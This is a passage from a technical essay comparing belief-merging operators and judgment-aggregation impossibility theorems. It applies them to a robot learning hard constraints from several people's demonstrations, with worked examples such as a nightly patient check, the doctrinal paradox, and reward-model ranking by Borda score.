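| Behaviour (e, r, p) | Distance for each of the three | Distance for each of the two | Sum | Maximum | Distances, largest first | People who accept it |
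|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0 |

Sum permits only 100, which has a total of 6. Leximin also permits only 100, because the list for 100 starts with three zeros. Maximum permits the five behaviours that nobody accepts and excludes the two that somebody accepts. Leximax permits only two of those five, 110 and 101.

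Under leximax, the robot enters with the camera on, which breaks all five people's constraints. This action differs on one feature from what the three accept and on two features from what the two accept. Under sum, the robot just enters, which breaks only two people's constraints but differs on every feature from what those two accept.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez also mention operators between sum and leximax that add powers of the distances, which lets the designer adjust how much weight the operator gives to consensus. With squares, 100 scores 18 while 110 and 101 score 11, which gives the same result as leximax. The result switches from sum's to leximax's at a power of about 1.2. The designer can't tell from the demonstrations whether the right power is 1 or 2.

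Sum, leximax and leximin satisfy all nine postulates with any distance. Sum also satisfies the majority postulate, and leximax also satisfies the arbitration postulate. The number of people who hold a view can have almost no effect on leximax's result. Even if a million more people accepted only 100, leximax would still permit 110 and 101 rather than 100.

The maximum operator fails IC6. If a sixth person accepts only 110, IC6 requires the new result to be 110 alone, because the merged result for the first five already included it. Maximum also keeps 010, 101 and 111, because each is within distance 2 of 110.

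### When a halfway point makes sense

Konieczny and Pino Pérez's example of four co-owners shows leximax at its best. Two of them want a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, whatever happens to the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park, also without an increase. The result under sum is to build all three and raise the rent. The result under leximax is to build either the tennis court or the car park and not raise the rent. This is a reasonable compromise because a tennis court is useful without a swimming pool, and it costs less to build one facility than three.

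Medical treatments often lack this property. If one doctor prescribes drug A alone (100) and another prescribes B and C, which work only together (011), leximax might return 110. The patient would then take A and B, although B is useless without C.

The night check can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the two people forbid entering because the patient is infectious. A robot that enters can carry the infection out of the room whether its camera is on or off. The compromise therefore doesn't help the two people, and it allows the camera use that the other three had forbidden.

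A halfway point makes sense if each feature adds to the harm independently of the others. But many hard constraints exist to prevent one particular harm, and violating one halfway may cause all of that harm.

### Does Hamming distance measure how bad a violation is?

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2008) consider the Hamming distance very meaningful when nothing more is known about the people. But designers usually know something about a robot's features, for example, that filming a patient is more serious than ringing a phone.

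They can include this by weighting the features differently. If a difference over the camera counts three times as much as the others, leximax no longer permits 110 or 101 in the five-person case, only 001, the phone alone, which has a distance of 2 for the three people and 3 for the two. Sum still gives 100, because when each person accepts a single string, sum amounts to a vote on each feature, and the three outvote the two on every feature whatever its weight.

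A distance must be symmetric, so leaving a camera off when someone requires it to be on counts the same as switching it on when someone forbids it. This seems wrong for a robot whose constraints are mainly prohibitions.

How a designer divides constraints into rules also matters. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe DA² operators, which measure the distance to each of a person's rules, combine these distances for that person, and then combine the results across people. The operators can also handle a person whose rules contradict each other. Suppose each of the three people has the rules "enter", "no camera" and "no phone". Counting the broken rules gives the Hamming distance. If each person instead has the single rule "enter and do nothing else", the same count gives the drastic distance.

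Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2008), in *Conflict-Based Merging Operators*, record which features are in dispute instead of only how many. For each person, they find the smallest sets of features that would have to change to reach a behaviour the person accepts. Choosing one such set for each person gives a conflict vector. In the five-person case, the vectors for 110 and 101 are

110: ({r}, {r}, {r}, {e, p}, {e, p})

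101: ({p}, {p}, {p}, {e, r}, {e, r})

The distances are the same for both, but a designer most worried about disputes over the camera can now prefer 101, because two people would disagree with it about the camera instead of three.

In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, two behaviours are each at distance 1 from all four people. All four dispute the same feature of the first behaviour, while each disputes a different feature of the second. An operator that uses only the distances can't choose between them, but one that minimises the number of distinct disputed features picks the first.

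Conflict-based operators include every operator that uses the Hamming or drastic distance. The postulates they satisfy depend on how the designer compares conflict vectors, and counting distinct disputed features can violate IC5. Suppose Ada disputes behaviour X over the camera and Ben disputes it over the phone, while both dispute behaviour Y only over entering. Applied to either person alone, the operator counts one disputed feature for each behaviour and permits both behaviours. Applied to Ada and Ben together, it counts two for X and one for Y, so it drops X, although IC5 requires it to keep both.

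### Counting people instead of features

With the drastic distance, a behaviour's total is the number of people whose constraints it breaks. Everaere and colleagues prove that sum, leximax and leximin then give the same result, which is 100 in the five-person case. This operator satisfies all nine postulates, as well as the majority and disjunction postulates. It satisfies the arbitration postulate only trivially, because the drastic distance treats all the behaviours a person rejects as equally bad.

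This operator has a strong case for hard constraints because it doesn't require us to assume that one violation is half as bad as another, and because the disjunction postulate rules out compromises like 110. But it still gives a broken privacy rule and a broken habit the same weight, and the three people still outvote the two completely.

Leximin with the Hamming distance always chooses from the outcomes this operator returns, and uses the distances only to break ties. In Everaere and colleagues' four-person example, the drastic distance leaves 001, 100 and 101 tied with two supporters each. Leximin chooses 101 because it is only one feature away from what each of the other two people accepts.

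A quota operator keeps everyone's constraints if they are compatible. Otherwise it permits every behaviour that satisfies μ and that at least k people accept. In the five-person case, a quota of two permits both 100 and 011, a quota of three permits only 100, and a quota of four permits nothing. In the three-person night check, a quota of two permits each method on its own in version 1 but nothing in version 2.

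Quota operators can therefore fail IC1, and they can also fail IC6. But they let a designer decide in advance how much support a behaviour needs, and they take less computation than an operator that has to search for the best-supported behaviour. A low quota gives the majority little protection, however. With a quota of two, the robot could use the camera and phone every night, although three of the five people forbid this.

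A designer can also set the quota as a share of the group. Requiring at least half gives 100 here. Unlike a fixed number, a share satisfies the majority postulate, because a small subgroup loses its influence as the rest of the group grows.

### Maximal consistent subsets

Operators based on maximal consistent subsets of the rules permit any behaviour that satisfies μ and follows every rule in at least one such subset, so their results depend on how people word their rules.

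If each of the five people has a single rule, such as "enter and do nothing else", the groups give 100 and 011. If they write separate rules for entering, the camera and the phone, the groups can mix rules from both sides. The operator then permits all seven behaviours that satisfy μ, including five that nobody accepts.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe ways to account for how many people hold each rule. One is to keep only the groups compatible with the most people, which gives 100 with either wording. According to their comparison, this method also satisfies the majority postulate but can still fail IC3, IC6 and IC8. Another method, choosing the groups that share the most rules with people's own lists, can fail only IC3 and IC4 of the nine IC postulates.

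### Which operator makes the best guess

If there is a single right answer and the five people are trying to identify it, the best operator depends on the mistakes they make. Everaere and colleagues analyse this using maximum likelihood. Suppose each person independently misclassifies each behaviour with the same probability p, below one half. The most likely answer is then the behaviour that the most people accept. With p = 0.2, each person who accepts 100 and rejects 011 multiplies the odds in favour of 100 by (0.8/0.2)², or 16. If three people do this and two do the reverse, even odds become 16 to 1 in favour of 100.

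If witnesses instead get individual features wrong, sum with the Hamming distance gives the most likely answer. Suppose each witness reports one string and has a 20% chance of getting each feature wrong. Each extra unit of total distance then makes a behaviour a quarter as likely, so 100, with a total of 6, is four times as likely as 110, with a total of 7.

Leximax's result can also be the best guess at the truth for some pattern of errors. Everaere and colleagues' proof uses a pattern in which large errors are vastly less probable than small ones. That pattern doesn't fit an inference method that mistakes a habit for a prohibition on everything else, because a single mistake can put the constraints learned from a person far from the truth.

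### A set of whole behaviours

In version 2 of the night check, each of the three people accepts one method alone and would also accept the robot doing nothing. Entering (100) is at distance 0 for Ben. It is at distance 1 for both Ada and Cleo, because they accept 000. The total is 2. The camera alone and the phone alone also total 2, any pair of methods totals 4, and all three together total 6. Sum with the Hamming distance therefore gives a tie:

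{100, 010, 001}

The robot may choose any one of these strings, so the merged constraint is "use exactly one method", which none of the three people had asked for. The robot can't store this as three separate permissions ("may enter", "may use the camera" and "may phone"), because it could then do all three at once, which has the worst total. It also can't store it as a list of forbidden methods, because each method appears in one of the permitted strings.

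Horn rules, which computers can process quickly, cannot express that constraint. They have forms such as "if A and B, then C" and "not both A and B". They can forbid every pair of methods, but any set of Horn rules that allows 100 and 010 also allows 000, which μ excludes. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) studies merging within restricted languages like this. Schwind and Marquis mention a proof that no adaptation of the sum or leximax operators to Horn rules satisfies IC6.

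Ben can also change this result by misleading the robot. If he convinces it that he would not accept it doing nothing (000), which μ already excludes, his permitted set shrinks from {000, 100} to {100}. His distance from both 010 and 001 then rises from 1 to 2. The totals for 010 and 001 rise to 3 while the total for 100 stays at 2, so the robot now has to enter. The robot could also make this mistake without being misled, because Ben enters every night and it never sees him do nothing.

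Everaere and colleagues prove that nobody can increase their own satisfaction by misreporting their constraints under quota operators or the sum of drastic distances. This holds for three measures of a person's satisfaction: whether the merged set contains any behaviour the person accepts, whether it contains only such behaviours, and what share of its behaviours the person accepts. Under leximin with the Hamming distance, it holds for all three measures when every person accepts exactly one behaviour, but not in general.

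### Including something that everyone accepts

In the five-person case, sum leaves the two people with nothing they accept, which Schwind and Marquis's consensus postulate rules out.

In their example, Alice, Bob and Charlie are travelling to Paris and disagree about where the Gare Saint-Lazare is. Alice believes it is in the north and west of the city. Bob believes it is in the south and more than 30 minutes from the airport. Charlie believes it is in the north and less than 30 minutes from the airport. The sum operator with the Hamming distance returns exactly Alice's view, which contradicts Bob's.

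A Pareto operator discards a possibility only if another is at least as close to everyone and closer to somebody. It leaves three possibilities here:

| Location | Over 30 minutes away? | Whose beliefs it fits |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | yes | Alice |
| North-west | no | Alice and Charlie |
| South-west | yes | Bob |

Everyone can keep their own beliefs, and Bob and Charlie also learn that the station is in the west, which nobody had disputed.

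For each person, Schwind and Marquis's other method takes the options that person accepts and uses an ordinary merging operator to pick the ones that suit the others best. It then combines these picks. With leximin and the Hamming distance, the method drops the first row of the table, so Alice learns something as well.

The Pareto operator works much worse for permissions. In the five-person case, any change that brings the robot closer to what the three accept takes it further from what the two accept, so the operator permits all seven behaviours and gives the robot no guidance beyond μ. Going through the people one at a time gives 100 and 011. Schwind and Marquis also prove that no operator can satisfy the consensus postulate together with IC2 and the majority postulate, so a designer who wants larger groups to prevail cannot also guarantee that everyone is represented in the result.

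Confluence operators allow more outcomes because a person's views may be uncertain. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's example, Mary wants a small, cheap car that isn't German. Peter wants either a small, expensive German car or a large, cheap car from elsewhere. For each candidate car, sum and leximax use only the nearer of Peter's two options, and they return cheap, non-German cars of either size. A confluence operator merges Mary's wish with each of Peter's options separately and keeps all the results. With leximax, this adds small cars that are either German or expensive, but not both. The method suits a robot that has narrowed Peter's constraints to two possibilities but can't determine which is right.

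### Egalitarian merging

*On Egalitarian Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) adapts fairness conditions from economics to merging. One of these, Sen–Hammond equity, applies when a choice between two options affects only two people, and the same person is worse off than the other under both options. The group must then rank the option that is better for this person at least as high as the other option.

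In their example, four behaviours lie in a row, one step apart. One person accepts the first and third, another accepts only the fourth, and the group has to choose between the first and second. The distances to the nearest behaviour each person accepts are 0 and 3 from the first behaviour, and 1 and 2 from the second. Equity favours the second because it is closer for the worse-off person, although neither person accepts it.

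Everaere and colleagues prove that leximax is essentially the only distance-based operator that satisfies this condition and all nine postulates. The proof assumes that a behaviour's score gets worse whenever one person's distance increases and the others stay the same. To find alternatives, they replace IC5 and IC6 with the weaker conditions of pre-IC operators.

One alternative is to choose the outcomes with the smallest median distance. Suppose one person accepts 000 and 100, another accepts only 001, and a third accepts only 100, with no fixed requirement. The median operator chooses 100, whose distances are 0, 2 and 0. It ignores how far the second person is from the result. It can also fail IC2. If one person accepts only 00 and two others accept both 00 and 01, the operator permits both outcomes, although only 00 is acceptable to everyone. A refined version avoids this by comparing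 the remaining distances when the medians tie.

Another operator converts each distance into a satisfaction score by subtracting it from the largest possible distance. It then keeps a running total of the scores, starting with the worst-off person, and adds up the running totals. In the same example, 000 gives scores of 2, 2 and 3, so its running totals are 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 13. The running totals for 100 are 1, 4 and 7, which add up to 12, so this operator chooses 000.

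This cumulative-sum operator satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which shifting some dissatisfaction from a worse-off person to a better-off one improves the result, as long as the better-off person does not end up worse off than the other. Ordinary sum fails the principle because such a shift leaves the total unchanged. In the five-person case, the cumulative-sum operator agrees with leximax on 110 and 101, which score 21 against 18 for 100.

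Everaere and colleagues recommend egalitarian operators when people are free to reject a result that is too far from their own position, and think majority operators suit sensors and databases. Residents can refuse a robot, so the advice seems relevant here. But a resident with a hard constraint may refuse as firmly at distance 1 as at distance 3. Leximax would then give all five people a reason to refuse, while sum would give only two people a reason.

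The usual operators also do not give the two people influence in proportion to their number. Haret examined two proportionality requirements and reports that established merging operators fail both.

### Matching the operator to the situation

The next table compares the results for the five-person case. Unless it says otherwise, distances are Hamming distances.

| Operator | What it permits | Standard postulates it can fail | Further conditions it satisfies |
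|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | none | majority |
| Maximum | 010, 001, 110, 101, 111 | IC6 | arbitration |
| Leximax | 110, 101 | none | arbitration, Sen–Hammond equity, Pigou–Dalton |
| Leximin | 100 | none | disjunction |
| Sum with drastic distance | 100 | none | majority, arbitration, disjunction |
| Quota of two | 100, 011 | IC1, IC6 | disjunction |
| Quota of one half | 100 | IC1, IC6 | majority, disjunction |
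| Maximal consistent subsets, ignoring numbers | 100 and 011, or all seven, depending on wording | IC3, IC6, IC8 | disjunction, if each person has a single rule |
| Maximal consistent subsets compatible with the most people | 100 | IC3, IC6, IC8 | majority |
| Pareto | all seven | IC6, IC8 | consensus |
| Each person's accepted options in turn | 100, 011 | IC5, IC6, IC8 | consensus, arbitration, disjunction |
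| Cumulative sum | 110, 101 | IC5, IC6 | Pigou–Dalton |

These operators differ mostly in how they treat behaviours that nobody accepts, so a designer should first ask whether a partial violation is less harmful than a complete one.

| Situation | Suitable operator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses misjudge whole behaviours | sum with drastic distance | It finds the most likely answer if errors are independent and equally common. |
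| Witnesses mistake individual features | sum with Hamming distance | Total distance then measures how unlikely the reports are. |
| People make claims of their own, and partial violations do less harm | leximax or cumulative sum | They avoid leaving a few people with a very large violation. |
| Hard constraints, where a partial violation can do full harm | sum with drastic distance, or leximin | They avoid compromises that everyone forbids when somebody accepts an alternative. |
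| The robot can ask for help if no behaviour has enough support | quota | It can return an empty set instead of forcing a choice. |
| Some features matter much more than others | weighted distance or conflict-based operator | The designer can state which differences matter. |
| People may exaggerate their constraints | sum with drastic distance, or quota | Misreporting doesn't help them on the three measures of satisfaction. |
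| People want a list of options to discuss before the robot acts | each person's accepted options in turn | Everyone finds something they accept on the list. |
| The robot is unsure which of several options a person accepts | confluence operator | It keeps the compromises for each possibility. |

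## Voting on constraints one at a time and the impossibility theorems

The merging operators compared so far rank whole behaviours, but a committee would more likely vote on each rule separately. For the night check, it would vote on whether to forbid entering, whether to forbid the camera and whether to forbid the phone. The fixed requirement μ then becomes a requirement that at least one method stay permitted. The votes in version 2 are as follows.

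| | Entering | Camera | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | forbid | forbid | permit |
| Ben | permit | forbid | forbid |
| Cleo | forbid | permit | forbid |
| Majority | forbid | forbid | forbid |

Each person leaves the robot one method, so each person's answers satisfy μ, but the majority forbids all three methods, which violates μ. In version 1, only one person forbids each method, so majority voting permits all three and the problem doesn't arise.

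### The doctrinal paradox

Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986 with an example about a court, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions similar observations by Poisson in 1837 and Vacca in 1921. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract prohibited a certain act and the defendant did it.

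| | Did the contract prohibit the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge follows the law, but the three majority answers together contradict it, a problem known as the doctrinal paradox. The defendant is liable if the court derives the verdict from its votes on the first two questions, but not if it votes on the verdict directly.

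*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority voting can give contradictory results whenever the agenda, the list of questions, allows a minimal conflicting set of three or more answers. In the court example, the set is "the contract prohibited it", "the defendant did it" and "not liable". In the night check example, it is the three prohibitions, which conflict only because of μ.

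Majority voting produces a consistent result if no minimal conflicting set has more than two members. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, so two conflicting answers could both win only if someone had given both. Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, give the example of a jury that votes on whether a suspect had a knife and whether the suspect was the murderer. The jurors agree that the murderer must have had a knife, so the only forbidden combination is that the suspect was the murderer but had no knife. Because that combination involves only two answers, majority voting can never produce it.

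### Two impossibility theorems

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows that the problem goes beyond majority voting. It concerns people whose judgments are complete, meaning they answer every question, and consistent, meaning their answers can all hold together. The theorem has four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
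- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and the same pattern of support has the same effect for every statement on the agenda, including negations.
- Anonymity: as in merging, it doesn't matter who holds which view.

No rule satisfies all four if the agenda contains two unconnected statements and their conjunction, as the court's does. The same is true if it contains "A or B" or "if A then B" instead of the conjunction.

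Versions 1 and 2 of the night check are enough to prove a similar result for three people. Under systematicity and anonymity, only the number of supporters matters. In version 2, two people support each prohibition. If two supporters are enough, the rule forbids every method and breaks μ. If two are not enough, the one person who permits each method prevails, because the group has to answer every question. Systematicity treats permissions and prohibitions alike, so one supporter must also be enough for a prohibition. But in version 1 each prohibition has exactly one supporter, so the rule would again forbid every method.

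Dietrich and List proved a stronger theorem in 2007, and Dokow and Holzman proved it independently. It drops anonymity and keeps only the first half of systematicity, independence, which requires the group's answer to a question to depend only on people's answers to that question. Different questions may therefore have different voting rules. The theorem adds unanimity preservation, which requires the group to adopt any set of judgments that everyone shares. If the questions are closely enough connected, the only rules that satisfy these two conditions along with universal domain and collective rationality are dictatorships, in which the group's judgments are always those of one fixed person. Arrow's theorem, the classic result on combining people's rankings, follows from this one.

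### Why only a dictator is left

The proof is easiest to follow if μ requires that exactly one method be permitted, perhaps because staff need to know in advance what the robot will do. Each person then permits one method and forbids the other two. A group is decisive for an answer if the rule adopts that answer whenever everyone in the group gives it and everyone else rejects it. List's proof, applied to this case, goes as follows.

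1. A group that is decisive for one answer is decisive for all of them. Suppose a group is decisive for forbidding the camera. Let its members choose entering and everyone else choose the camera. Nobody permits the phone, so the rule forbids it. The rule also forbids the camera, because the group is decisive for that. It must therefore permit entering, which only the group supports, so the group is decisive for that answer too. Similar steps connect all six possible answers.
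2. A decisive group stays decisive when more people join it. Let the original members choose entering, the new members the phone and everyone else the camera. The rule permits entering, so it must forbid the camera. The people who support forbidding the camera are exactly the enlarged group.
3. If two groups are decisive, the people who belong to both are decisive. Let those people choose the phone, the rest of the first group the camera and everyone else entering. Everyone in the first group forbids entering, and everyone in the second forbids the camera, so the rule forbids both. That leaves the phone, which only the people in both groups support.
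4. The group of all people is decisive, and the empty group is not. By step 3, there is a smallest decisive group that lies inside every other. If it had two or more members, one member alone would not be decisive. Because the rule must answer every question, everyone except that member would then be decisive. But that group doesn't contain the smallest one, which is a contradiction. The smallest group is therefore a single person, and by step 2 every group that includes this person is decisive.

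With 100 demonstrators, a rule that satisfied all four conditions would have to copy one person's choice of method and ignore the other 99. This is hard to see from unanimity preservation and independence separately, because each seems harmless and neither refers to a dictator.

### Which agendas the theorem covers

Dokow and Holzman also found exactly which agendas lead to dictatorship. Szegedy and Xu explain that if each question can be answered either way, the impossibility holds exactly when the set of answer strings that μ allows is totally blocked and is not an affine subspace.

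We check for total blockedness by drawing arrows between answers. If a minimal conflicting set contains answers a and b, then a and the rest of the set imply "not b", so we draw an arrow from a to "not b". The set of strings is totally blocked if we can get from any answer to any other by following arrows.

A set of strings is an affine subspace if, for any three members, it also contains the string that has a 1 exactly where an odd number of the three do. For such sets, an odd-sized group can avoid the impossibility with a parity rule, under which the answer is yes whenever an odd number of people vote yes. But a second yes vote can reverse the effect of the first, and Dokow and Holzman question whether the rule should count as an escape. The exception disappears if we require monotonicity, which means that extra support never hurts an answer. Nehring and Puppe proved that total blockedness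 alone then determines whether the impossibility holds.

In the original night check, the only minimal conflicting set consists of the three prohibitions. If the robot may not use two of the methods, the third must stay permitted, so the arrows run only from prohibitions to permissions. The set is therefore not totally blocked, and the agenda allows a rule without a dictator, such as permitting every method that anyone permits. This rule always satisfies μ because each person permits at least one method. Pooled inference has the same effect, since it forbids only what nobody did.

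If exactly one method must be permitted, permitting two is also a conflict. This adds arrows from permissions to prohibitions, which makes the set totally blocked. The set is not an affine subspace, because adding 100, 010 and 001 modulo 2 gives 111, which μ excludes.

| Methods that must be permitted | Allowed strings (1 = permitted) | An independent rule without a dictator |
|---|---|---|
| at least one | all except 000 | permit what anyone permits |
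| at most one | 000, 100, 010, 001 | permit only what everyone permits |
| exactly one | 100, 010, 001 | none |

A designer can therefore often avoid the theorem by letting the vote determine which methods are permitted and leaving the robot to choose among them. But the rule "permit what anyone permits" gives people little protection, because one person's permission overrides everyone else's prohibition. The rule also violates systematicity, because one supporter is enough for a permission but not for a prohibition. This violation seems acceptable for an agent that must have at least one permitted method.

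### Requiring more than a majority

A supermajority threshold is a compromise. Suppose the robot has m methods and must keep at least one, and a rule forbids a method only if more than (m−1)/m of the people forbid it. Fewer than 1/m of the people then permit any given forbidden method. If the rule forbade all m methods, fewer than m × 1/m of the people, or less than the whole group, would permit at least one. Somebody would then have to forbid every method, which would violate μ. So if each person's answers satisfy μ, the rule can't forbid all m methods.

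List gives the general result that a threshold above (k−1)/k prevents contradictions, where k is the size of the largest minimal conflicting set. Support equal to this fraction is not enough. In Version 2, exactly two thirds of the people support each of the three prohibitions, and accepting all three would break μ.

The drawback is that no prohibition passes in version 2, so the robot may use any method. With ten methods, the rule would permit the camera even if 90 of 100 residents objected to it. List warns that supermajority rules let small minorities block decisions. In a committee, a blocked decision often leaves things as they are, but here a blocked prohibition leaves the robot free to do what most people object to.

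The rule is more attractive when the demonstrators are witnesses to one standard. In the earlier example with 11 witnesses, requiring nine to agree removed most of the false prohibitions. Because nine of 11 is more than four-fifths, the same threshold would also prevent conflicts involving up to five prohibitions. But the designer has to know k, and with complicated constraints k can be so large that only unanimous prohibitions are safe.

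### Other ways out

The robot could leave some questions unanswered. But Dietrich and List, and independently Dokow and Holzman, built on work by Gärdenfors to show that if the group must still accept everything that follows from the answers it does give, the other conditions allow only oligarchies. An oligarchy is a fixed set of people whose shared answers become the group's answers, and any question on which they disagree stays open. If everybody is an oligarch, this is a unanimity rule. In version 2, no method has everyone for or against it, so the unanimity rule would settle nothing. Leaving everything open is useful only if the robot can ask for help or has some other way to choose.

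Under a premise-based rule, people vote on the reasons first, and the prohibitions are derived from the results. Suppose it is wrong for the robot to use the camera if and only if the light wakes the patient and the patient's sleep matters more than the check. Three nurses split as the judges did: one accepts both reasons, and each of the other two accepts a different one. Each reason then has a majority, so the robot is forbidden to use the camera, although only one nurse would have forbidden it. This result makes sense if the nurses judge each reason well.

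The opposite can also happen. Suppose either a loss of privacy or a bright light would be enough to forbid the camera. Ada objects only to the loss of privacy, Ben objects only to the light, and Cleo objects to neither. A majority rejects each reason, so a premise-based rule permits the camera even though two of the three people would forbid it. If Ada and Ben are patients in the room, they arguably should not lose their protection because their reasons differ. Premise-based rules also require people's reasons, which demonstrations don't reveal.

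A designer could instead fix an order of priority among the questions, so that each vote limits the later ones. If the order is entering, camera, phone, the majority in version 2 forbids entering and then the camera, so the phone must stay permitted even though two people forbid it. Whichever method comes last survives, so whoever sets the order effectively chooses the method. That choice is easier to defend if the order reflects how serious the prohibitions are. A designer more concerned about filming patients than about ringing a phone could put the camera first.

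Distance-based rules select the allowed set of answers closest to everyone's answers. For the three judges, adding up the Hamming distances gives a three-way tie between the judges' own sets of answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia also reports Duddy and Piggins's objection that this distance counts some disagreements twice. If two judges agree that the defendant did the act but disagree about the contract, they must also disagree about liability, so the Hamming distance is 2 even though they have only one underlying disagreement.

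The distance-based rule can also take a lot of computation. The average-voter rule reduces this by considering only the sets of answers that people gave and choosing the one closest to the rest. The chosen set of prohibitions always matches at least one person's full set, which is useful for safety procedures that are dangerous to mix.

### Profiles on which majority voting works

The theorems require a rule to handle every possible profile, but the disagreements in a real group may follow a pattern. List describes one such pattern, unidimensional alignment, in which people can be placed in a single line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. Demonstrators could be aligned this way if they differ mainly in how cautious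 they are.

Version 2 is not aligned. Ben alone permits entering, Cleo alone permits the camera, and Ada alone permits the phone. Each of them would have to stand at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends.

The designer can check whether majority voting is consistent without finding such a line. Dietrich and List proved that it is consistent on a profile exactly when every minimal conflicting set contains at least one answer that lacks a majority. A program that has already listed the conflicting sets can test this condition directly. If the condition holds, the robot can use the majority's answers. Otherwise it has to use another rule, and the combined procedure no longer satisfies independence.

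Allowing a rule to be inconsistent on rare occasions does little to widen the choice of rules. In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) studied agendas like the court's, assuming that each judge answers the first two questions by tossing a coin. They proved that any rule that is almost always consistent must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same answer. Their theorem doesn't weaken as the number of people grows, unlike an earlier one by Nehama. Majority voting in this setting is inconsistent about 9% of the time with three judges, and the rate approaches 25% as the number of judges increases.

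But people who do the same job rarely answer at random. If most of them share most of their constraints, majority voting may fail much less often than these figures suggest, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Does an agent need independence?

Merging operators avoid the impossibility theorems because they violate independence. This seems sensible when constraints are connected. For example, whether the robot should respect Ada's ban on entering may well depend on whether it can use the phone instead. A rule that uses only the votes on entering cannot account for this.

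The best argument for independence is that it helps prevent manipulation. Dietrich and List proved that a rule satisfies independence and monotonicity if and only if nobody can change the group's answer to a question in their favour by misreporting their judgments. In the court example, the premise-based rule gives the verdict "liable", but the third judge could prevent this by pretending to believe that the defendant did not do the act. Similarly, a demonstrator who knows that the robot is learning could avoid a method just to influence the result.

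This definition counts more lies as manipulation than the one behind the earlier result that nobody benefits from lying when the robot permits the behaviours that the most people accept. Suppose four people accept only entering, four accept only the camera and one, Dan, accepts only the phone. Entering and the camera tie, so the robot permits both. If Dan pretends to accept only the camera, the camera wins alone and the robot forbids entering. This counts as manipulation under Dietrich and List's definition, because Dan rejects entering and his lie got it forbidden. But he is no better off on the earlier measures of satisfaction, because he rejects the camera as well. The earlier measures seem more relevant for an agent that has to choose a whole behaviour.

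Independence also limits the influence of whoever writes the agenda, since adding a question cannot change the answers to the others. Without it, the result can depend heavily on which options are listed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the training of language models, where people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns a score for each response. The paper shows that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

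Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. If we add a near-copy of B that everyone likes slightly less than B, A beats each of the other two 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats its copy, for an average of 70%. B now ranks first by average win rate, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-copies.

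Even with independence, rephrasing the questions can change the result. The court can vote separately on the verdict or on each of the two premises, and whether the defendant is found liable depends on which it does. It would be more useful for a designer to fix the list of features before looking at the demonstrations. Counting how many people accept each whole behaviour also avoids problems with duplicate features, because adding a copy of a feature doesn't change which behaviours anyone accepts. With these precautions, the agent doesn't need independence.

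### When merging and voting disagree

*Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2015) compares two ways of answering a question from a group's views. One merges everyone's views and then derives the answer from the result. The other derives each person's answer and then combines the answers.

In one of their examples, adapted here to the robot, one person wants the camera and phone both off, and two people want both on. All three agree that the two devices should be in the same state, so any voting rule that respects unanimity must keep them in the same state. But a merging operator that minimizes the sum of squared Hamming distances would have the robot switch on exactly one device, which all three people reject, because the sum is 8 for both off, 4 for both on and 3 for either device alone.

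The other example has five people who each accept one combination. Two accept the phone alone, one accepts the camera alone, one accepts both and one accepts neither. If they vote only on whether to use the phone alone, the majority says no by three to two. But merging with summed Hamming distances chooses the phone alone, because its total distance is 4 and the other combinations total 5, 5 and 6. Everaere and colleagues prove that most of the usual distance-based operators do the same.

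Merging gives the more useful answer in the second example because the three people who say no disagree about what the robot should do instead, and each alternative has only one supporter. In the first example, the vote correctly preserves what everyone agrees on.

The two approaches can be made to agree if the agenda contains a separate question for every whole behaviour. Everaere and colleagues show that each merging operator then corresponds to exactly one way of aggregating judgments, and that several merging postulates correspond to voting conditions, as IC3 does to anonymity. With 20 features, the agenda would contain more than a million questions. Nobody could answer them all, but a program that has inferred each person's permitted set can work out the answers.

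### Limits on speed, distance and other quantities

Many constraints set a number, such as a maximum speed. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the impossibility results to questions with many possible answers. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the first two. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion. But €106,000 times 26 million is only €2,756 billion, so the medians are inconsistent even though each expert's estimates are consistent. Similarly, the length of a robot's route must equal its average speed times its travel time.

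Their theorem covers any problem with a minimal conflicting set of values for more than two variables. It keeps universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence, and adds two conditions:

- Pairwise neutrality: if a group splits between two sets of values and one side wins, that side would still win if the two sides exchanged values.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: the result doesn't change if one more person adopts it as their own judgment.

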